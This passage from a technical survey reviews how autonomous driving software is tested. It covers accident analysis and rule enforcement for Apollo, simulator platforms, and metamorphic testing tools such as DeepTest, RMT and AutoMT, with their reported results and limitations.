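Random generation is also a weak baseline. The authors say that adapting the code of AV-Fuzzer, an earlier search tool, would have taken too much work, so they compared their list of issues with published ones instead. AVUnit found more kinds of issue but missed a failure at sharp turns reported by another tool, ComOpT. They attribute the missed failure to the shape of the roads and plan to test on more maps.

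### Causes, prevention and repair

Poskitt and colleagues later studied why such failures happen and what to do about them. For *ACAV* (2024), Sun, Poskitt and colleagues adapted AVUnit's search program to record accidents involving Apollo 7.0. They kept 110 recordings, excluding accidents in which an NPC vehicle had hit Apollo's car from behind or Apollo's car had already stopped at its destination.

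ACAV first cuts the parts of a recording unrelated to the accident. It then plots Apollo's planned progress along the road against time, with the other vehicles as blocks that the curve must avoid. The recording shows where those vehicles went next, so ACAV can compare their real movements with Apollo's predictions. If the curve avoids the predicted blocks but hits a real one, the prediction was wrong. If the prediction was right and the curve still hits a block, the plan was at fault. If the plan was safe, the car must have failed to follow it, for example by skidding.

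ACAV identified causes in 103 of the 110 recordings. But all the accidents happened in rain or snow, and ACAV listed loss of control as a cause in all 103, which doesn't help an engineer much. A second experiment is better evidence because the researchers put eight known faults into Apollo, so they knew the right answers for the 1,206 accidents they recorded. ACAV was correct for 96% of the accidents caused by prediction faults and 86% of those caused by planning faults.

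Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built *REDriver* to prevent violations during the drive. It checks Apollo's planned trajectory against LawBreaker's formulas. If the robustness falls below a threshold, REDriver works out which quantity, such as speed or position, it should change to raise the robustness most effectively, and adjusts the plan. It could enforce seven of the 14 traffic laws in the test. The team says it could not enforce the other seven because the simulator lacked features such as fog lights.

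At one junction, Apollo obeyed the formula for traffic lights in 40 of 100 runs without REDriver and in 99 with the best threshold. Much of this improvement came from making Apollo drive on at green lights where it had hesitated, so not all of it concerns safety. At a T-junction with heavy traffic, the number of successful runs rose only from 45 to 55, because Apollo's own emergency stops override REDriver. At a junction of one-way roads, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 made REDriver intervene too readily and cut the number of successful runs from 96 to 35.

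REDriver's corrections apply to one moment and are hard for people to interpret. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *FixDrive*, call such corrections a last resort and propose changing the driving strategy instead. FixDrive uses robustness to find the moment of a violation and the near miss just before it. It then gives a description and pictures of both to a version of GPT-4, which writes a general driving rule. For example, if the car enters a junction on green with an obstacle within 20 metres, a rule might set its speed to 30 km/h until it leaves the junction. An engineer can read the rule and reject it. The analysis takes up to 15 minutes and costs about $0.08 per violation, but it runs between drives, so the language model's slowness doesn't matter on the road.

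In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) applied similar rules to AI agents. For example, a rule can make an agent ask for confirmation before it transfers money to someone outside the user's family. They also tested AgentSpec on FixDrive's driving scenarios, where it prevented all the violations. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

### Testing after LGSVL

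LGSVL is no longer maintained. Cheng, Briand and Zhou (2026) describe it in *Drivora* as deprecated, citing a 2022 notice, and say this makes tools built on it difficult to reuse. Zhou was also the first author of the AVUnit paper. Their platform, Drivora, uses CARLA, which they call the most widely adopted simulator for evaluating driving systems. Drivora includes 12 driving systems and five testing methods, and can run several simulations at once. The number of scenarios it runs in a given time grows almost in proportion to the number of parallel simulations, which would make a big difference to searches that take 6 to 14 hours per run.

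Drivora can also run the system under test on several cars in a scenario. EVITA, Cavaleri and colleagues' tool for testing interactions, runs it on every car. It too uses a genetic algorithm, but it looks for scenarios with many varied interactions and as few cars as possible. It counts an interaction when a car changes its planned trajectory, probably because of another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign.

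On a street layout in Sunnyvale, California, EVITA produced 53 collisions of 14 types between Apollo-driven cars. DoppelTest, an earlier tool that also uses several Apollo-driven cars, produced 30 collisions of 4 types. Because Apollo drives every car, nobody has to work out whether a scripted vehicle caused the crash. Scripted vehicles are still useful for testing how Apollo handles people who drive quite differently from it.

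## Metamorphic testing: checking how a driving model's output changes

AVUnit and LawBreaker check a drive against a written standard. In metamorphic testing, the tester instead runs the software on two related inputs and compares the outputs. This also avoids the oracle problem, because the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input.

### The sine example

Suppose a program f is meant to compute sines, and the tester has no table of correct values. The sine function repeats every 2π, so f(x) and f(x + 2π) must agree. If the program returns 0.84 for x = 1 and 0.79 for x = 1 + 2π, it has a fault, although the comparison doesn't show which value is wrong. The requirement that the two outputs agree is a metamorphic relation, a rule for how a program's output should change or stay the same when its input changes in a given way.

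A program can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. If it computes cosines instead of sines, its output still repeats every 2π, so it passes. A second relation, f(−x) = −f(x), exposes the mistake, because the cosines of x and −x are equal. But a program that always returns 0 satisfies both relations.

### Rain, fog and snow

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to three neural networks from a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online education company. The networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, predict a steering angle from camera images. The researchers altered the images with blur, fog, rain and other effects, and required the steering to stay nearly the same. Because a car can safely follow a road at slightly different angles, they did not require an exact match. They compared each network's new prediction with the human-labelled angle for the original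 image, and allowed a squared error of up to λ times its average squared error on the original images. This makes the test less strict, but it requires a known answer, which a pure metamorphic test does not.

With the tolerance λ set to 5, they counted 6,339 errors, of which 4,112 came from Rambo in fog. A manual check found 130 false alarms. The count depends heavily on the tolerance. For rain, it falls from 6,133 when λ is 1 to 63 when λ is 10.

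DeepTest simulated rain by drawing lines over the image, so a strange prediction could be caused by the artificial image. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) trained an image generator on YouTube footage to redraw sunny scenes in snow or heavy rain. The paper counted a prediction as inconsistent if the steering angle changed by more than a set bound. In rain, the Chauffeur network had 710 inconsistencies with a bound of 10 degrees and 71 with a bound of 40. Another network, Autumn, had 5,279 with either bound, so all of those changes exceeded 40 degrees. That is a severe failure, but the experiment can't show whether real rain would also cause it.

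### How RMT works

*DeepTest* and *DeepRoad* only covered changes that should not affect the steering. With RMT, a tester can also require the output to change, such as a lower speed when a pedestrian appears. Yao Deng, Xi Zheng, Tianyi Zhang, Huai Liu, Guannan Lou, Miryung Kim and Tsong Yueh Chen (2020) describe it in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, which *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* published in 2023. The AVUnit paper appeared in the same journal that year, but the Chen and Liu who co-wrote it are different people. Poskitt's February 2026 CV, from Singapore Management University, lists AVUnit and LawBreaker but no paper on metamorphic testing.

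RMT checks a rule in five steps:

1. The tester writes an if-then rule in plain English. In one rule, the "if" part is "a pedestrian appears on the roadside" and the "then" part is that the ego vehicle should slow down by at least 30%.
2. A parser matches the nouns in the "if" part against a list of road elements, such as lanes, signs, vehicles, pedestrians and weather. The match doesn't have to be exact. "Person" has a similarity of 0.89 to "pedestrian", above the threshold of 0.75. The parser then matches the verb to one of three operations, which are add, remove and replace. "Appears" becomes "add".
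3. The parser turns the "then" part into a formula. If x₁ is the predicted speed for the original image and x₂ the prediction for the altered one, the formula is (x₁ − x₂)/x₁ ≥ 30%.
4. RMT alters the image. To add a pedestrian, it pastes in a cut-out from another photograph at the edge of the road, which it finds from a map labelling every pixel. An image generator removes or replaces objects, and another changes the weather or the time of day. RMT skips unsuitable images, such as those where something already occupies the spot.
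5. RMT gives both images to the driving model and checks the two predictions against the formula.

Suppose the model predicts 10 metres per second for the empty road. With the pedestrian added, it must predict 7 or less. A prediction of 6.5, a 35% drop, passes, but RMT reports a violation for a prediction of 8, which is only a 20% drop. A model that predicted 30 metres per second without the pedestrian and 20 with the pedestrian would also pass, because its prediction drops by 33%, even on a street where both speeds are unsafe.

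### What RMT found

Deng and colleagues tested three models that predict speed or steering from a single image: Epoch, and two that they adapted from the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet101. They ran all seven rules on all three models. From 942 road images, RMT generated 3,846 new ones, a total that apparently counts 532 pedestrian images twice because two rules use them. It detected 2,184 abnormal predictions from Epoch, 1,314 from VGG16 and 941 from ResNet101. The share of tests that violated each rule was:

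| Change to the image | Required response | Tests | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pedestrian | Slow down | 532 | 55.3% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Add a speed limit sign | Slow down | 425 | 57.4% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Add a pedestrian | Slow down by at least 30% | 532 | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Add a pedestrian, then move them closer | Slow down, then slow down more | 335 | 71.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
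| Remove lane lines | Keep the same steering | 476 | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Replace buildings with trees | Keep the same steering | 604 | 1.5% | 42.4% | 0% |
| Change day to night | Slow down | 942 | 93.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |

The three models had similar average errors in predicting speed on the original images, yet Epoch did far worse on the speed rules. This is a good argument for the method, since an ordinary accuracy score would not have shown the difference.

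The results for the pedestrian rules are harder to interpret. ResNet101 passed the plain "slow down" rule in 87% of tests, but that rule counts any decrease as a pass. When the researchers required a drop of at least 10%, the model failed 89% of the tests. Most of its passes were therefore drops of less than 10%, and some may have been chance fluctuations. A 30% drop is a strict requirement for a single image, because a driver who notices a pedestrian brakes over a second or two, and the handbook rule behind this test gives no percentage. The 30% rule alone accounts for over half of ResNet101's abnormal predictions.

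The team also asked 64 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk whether the violations were real errors, and excluded the three with less than a year's driving experience. The raters saw 345 image pairs with VGG16's predictions and scored, from 1 to 7, how real each altered image looked and how reasonable the new prediction was. Most images scored well for realism, although those with trees in place of buildings averaged only about 4.7.

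If the violations were real errors, the raters should have found the predictions unreasonable. For most rules, however, they gave the predictions a median of 6 out of 7, which means they thought the model had behaved sensibly. Ratings were lower only for the rules about trees and night-time, with averages of 4 and 5. These ratings don't support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that drivers regarded the violations as likely errors. The study doesn't show that the violations were harmless either, because the sample contained few of them (about 5% of the pairs for the pedestrian rules). The researchers acknowledge this imbalance and plan to correct it.

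### Relations written by language models

Somebody still has to think of the relations. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extract them from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Three of the team also co-wrote RMT. Three models each drafted a relation for every rule, and an automatic check selected the most consistent draft. Another model described the road scene in a piece of footage so that AutoMT could choose a relation that applied there. An image editor then made the change the relation specified, and a video generator turned the result into a short clip.

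Three experts agreed with over 93% of the relations. One of their objections, that a car already below the speed limit has no reason to slow down, also applies to RMT's rule about speed limit signs. AutoMT tries to avoid this problem by considering the car's current speed when it selects a relation.

AutoMT's violation rates on six driving models ranged from 9% to 28%, higher in every comparison than those from nine handwritten relations. Its weak point was test generation, where only 41% of the German tests and 48% of the Californian ones were valid, mainly because the image editor often failed to make the requested change.

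Liang and colleagues also asked 15 licensed drivers to judge 118 tests. The drivers' judgments matched the relations' results in 66.2% of cases. Both identified a fault in 29.3% of cases, only the relation did in 14.8%, and only the drivers did in 19%. So the drivers saw nothing wrong in about a third of the reported violations, and the relations missed about 39% of the faults that the drivers saw. In one missed case, AutoMT added a red light and the car slowed down without stopping, but the relation only required it to slow down.

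### Sequences of relations

Most relations compare an altered scene with the original. *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) also compares altered scenes with one another. For instance, a tester adds a red car ahead, then changes its colour to blue. The colour shouldn't affect the steering, but Chauffeur violated this relation in 36% of tests. Rambo violated the relation for a change from light to heavy rain in 51.5% of tests.

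The team wrote 75 such relations, and the three models they tested violated them in 13% to 22% of cases on average. These rates also depend on the tolerance. Chauffeur's average was 22% at the chosen threshold, 37.8% at half that threshold and 7.3% at 2.5 times it. All three models come from the same Udacity competition as those in *DeepTest*, so the results are weak evidence about current driving systems.

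### Larger systems and whole drives

Researchers have also applied metamorphic testing to parts of Apollo. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work by Z. Q. Zhou and L. Sun (not the AVUnit authors), who altered Apollo's lidar data and found unknown faults in its object detection. In the doctoral thesis *Validating Autonomous Driving*, Zhang (2025) found that Apollo's camera perception gave conflicting results. AVUnit's experiments could not have found either problem because they bypassed perception.

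A simulator can be faulty as well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing autonomous driving simulations*, found four significant defects in CARLA using relations that ChatGPT drafted and experts refined. In specification-based testing, such defects may lead a tester to blame the driving system for an error caused by the simulator.

Newer work applies relations to whole simulated drives. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) introduced CoCoMEGA, which searches for scenarios and changes to them that together violate a relation. Its successor, CoCoMagic, looks for cases where two versions of a driving system differ in how badly they violate a relation. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain that a difference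 between two versions doesn't show whether an update made the car less safe, so they use the relation to judge this. CoCoMagic starts its search from recorded driving conditions and penalises scenarios that differ greatly from them.

In tests on InterFuser, CoCoMagic found more distinct, severe differences between versions than simpler searches did. InterFuser is an end-to-end system, meaning it learns to go from sensor data to driving decisions instead of relying on separate modules. The July 2026 paper *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* still describes metamorphic checks as playing a limited role in guiding further tests, though CoCoMEGA and CoCoMagic are exceptions.

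*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tests two other end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, without metamorphic relations. Both drove well in steady traffic but much worse among vehicles that created dangerous situations. The comparison resembles a metamorphic test, but it doesn't define how far a model's score may fall before the model fails the test.

### Relations and specifications compared

A relation is usually easier to write than a specification, because the tester only has to state one expected effect of one change, while a specification has to cover whatever matters about the drive. RMT also took only 143 seconds to generate and check all the images for a pedestrian rule, compared with several hours for one of AVUnit's searches. Since RMT starts from photographs, it tests how a learned model responds to what a camera records.

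But neither method avoids the problem of choosing numbers. RMT's 30% is as much a human judgement as LawBreaker's time limits.

Relations also miss any error that affects both outputs equally. A model that steers 5 degrees too far left in sunshine and in rain satisfies every relation that requires the same steering in both. In a simulator, the car would drift out of its lane, and a lane-keeping specification would catch the error. AVUnit's red-light formula would similarly catch the car that slowed for a red light without stopping, because the formula requires a speed of zero.

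RMT checks predictions for still images and never uses the predicted speed to move a car, so it can't show whether the car would have stopped before reaching the pedestrian. Metamorphic testing can avoid this limit, as CoCoMagic does by simulating drives. Similarly, AVUnit's experiments bypassed perception, but its formulas don't require that.

A metamorphic relation can catch problems that a specification misses. Suppose a specification requires a car to stay at least 0.5 metres from other vehicles, and the car's smallest gap is 2 metres in clear weather and 0.6 metres in light fog. Both runs pass, with robustness values of 1.5 and 0.1. A relation requiring the robustness to stay roughly the same in light fog would reveal the drop before it led to a collision.
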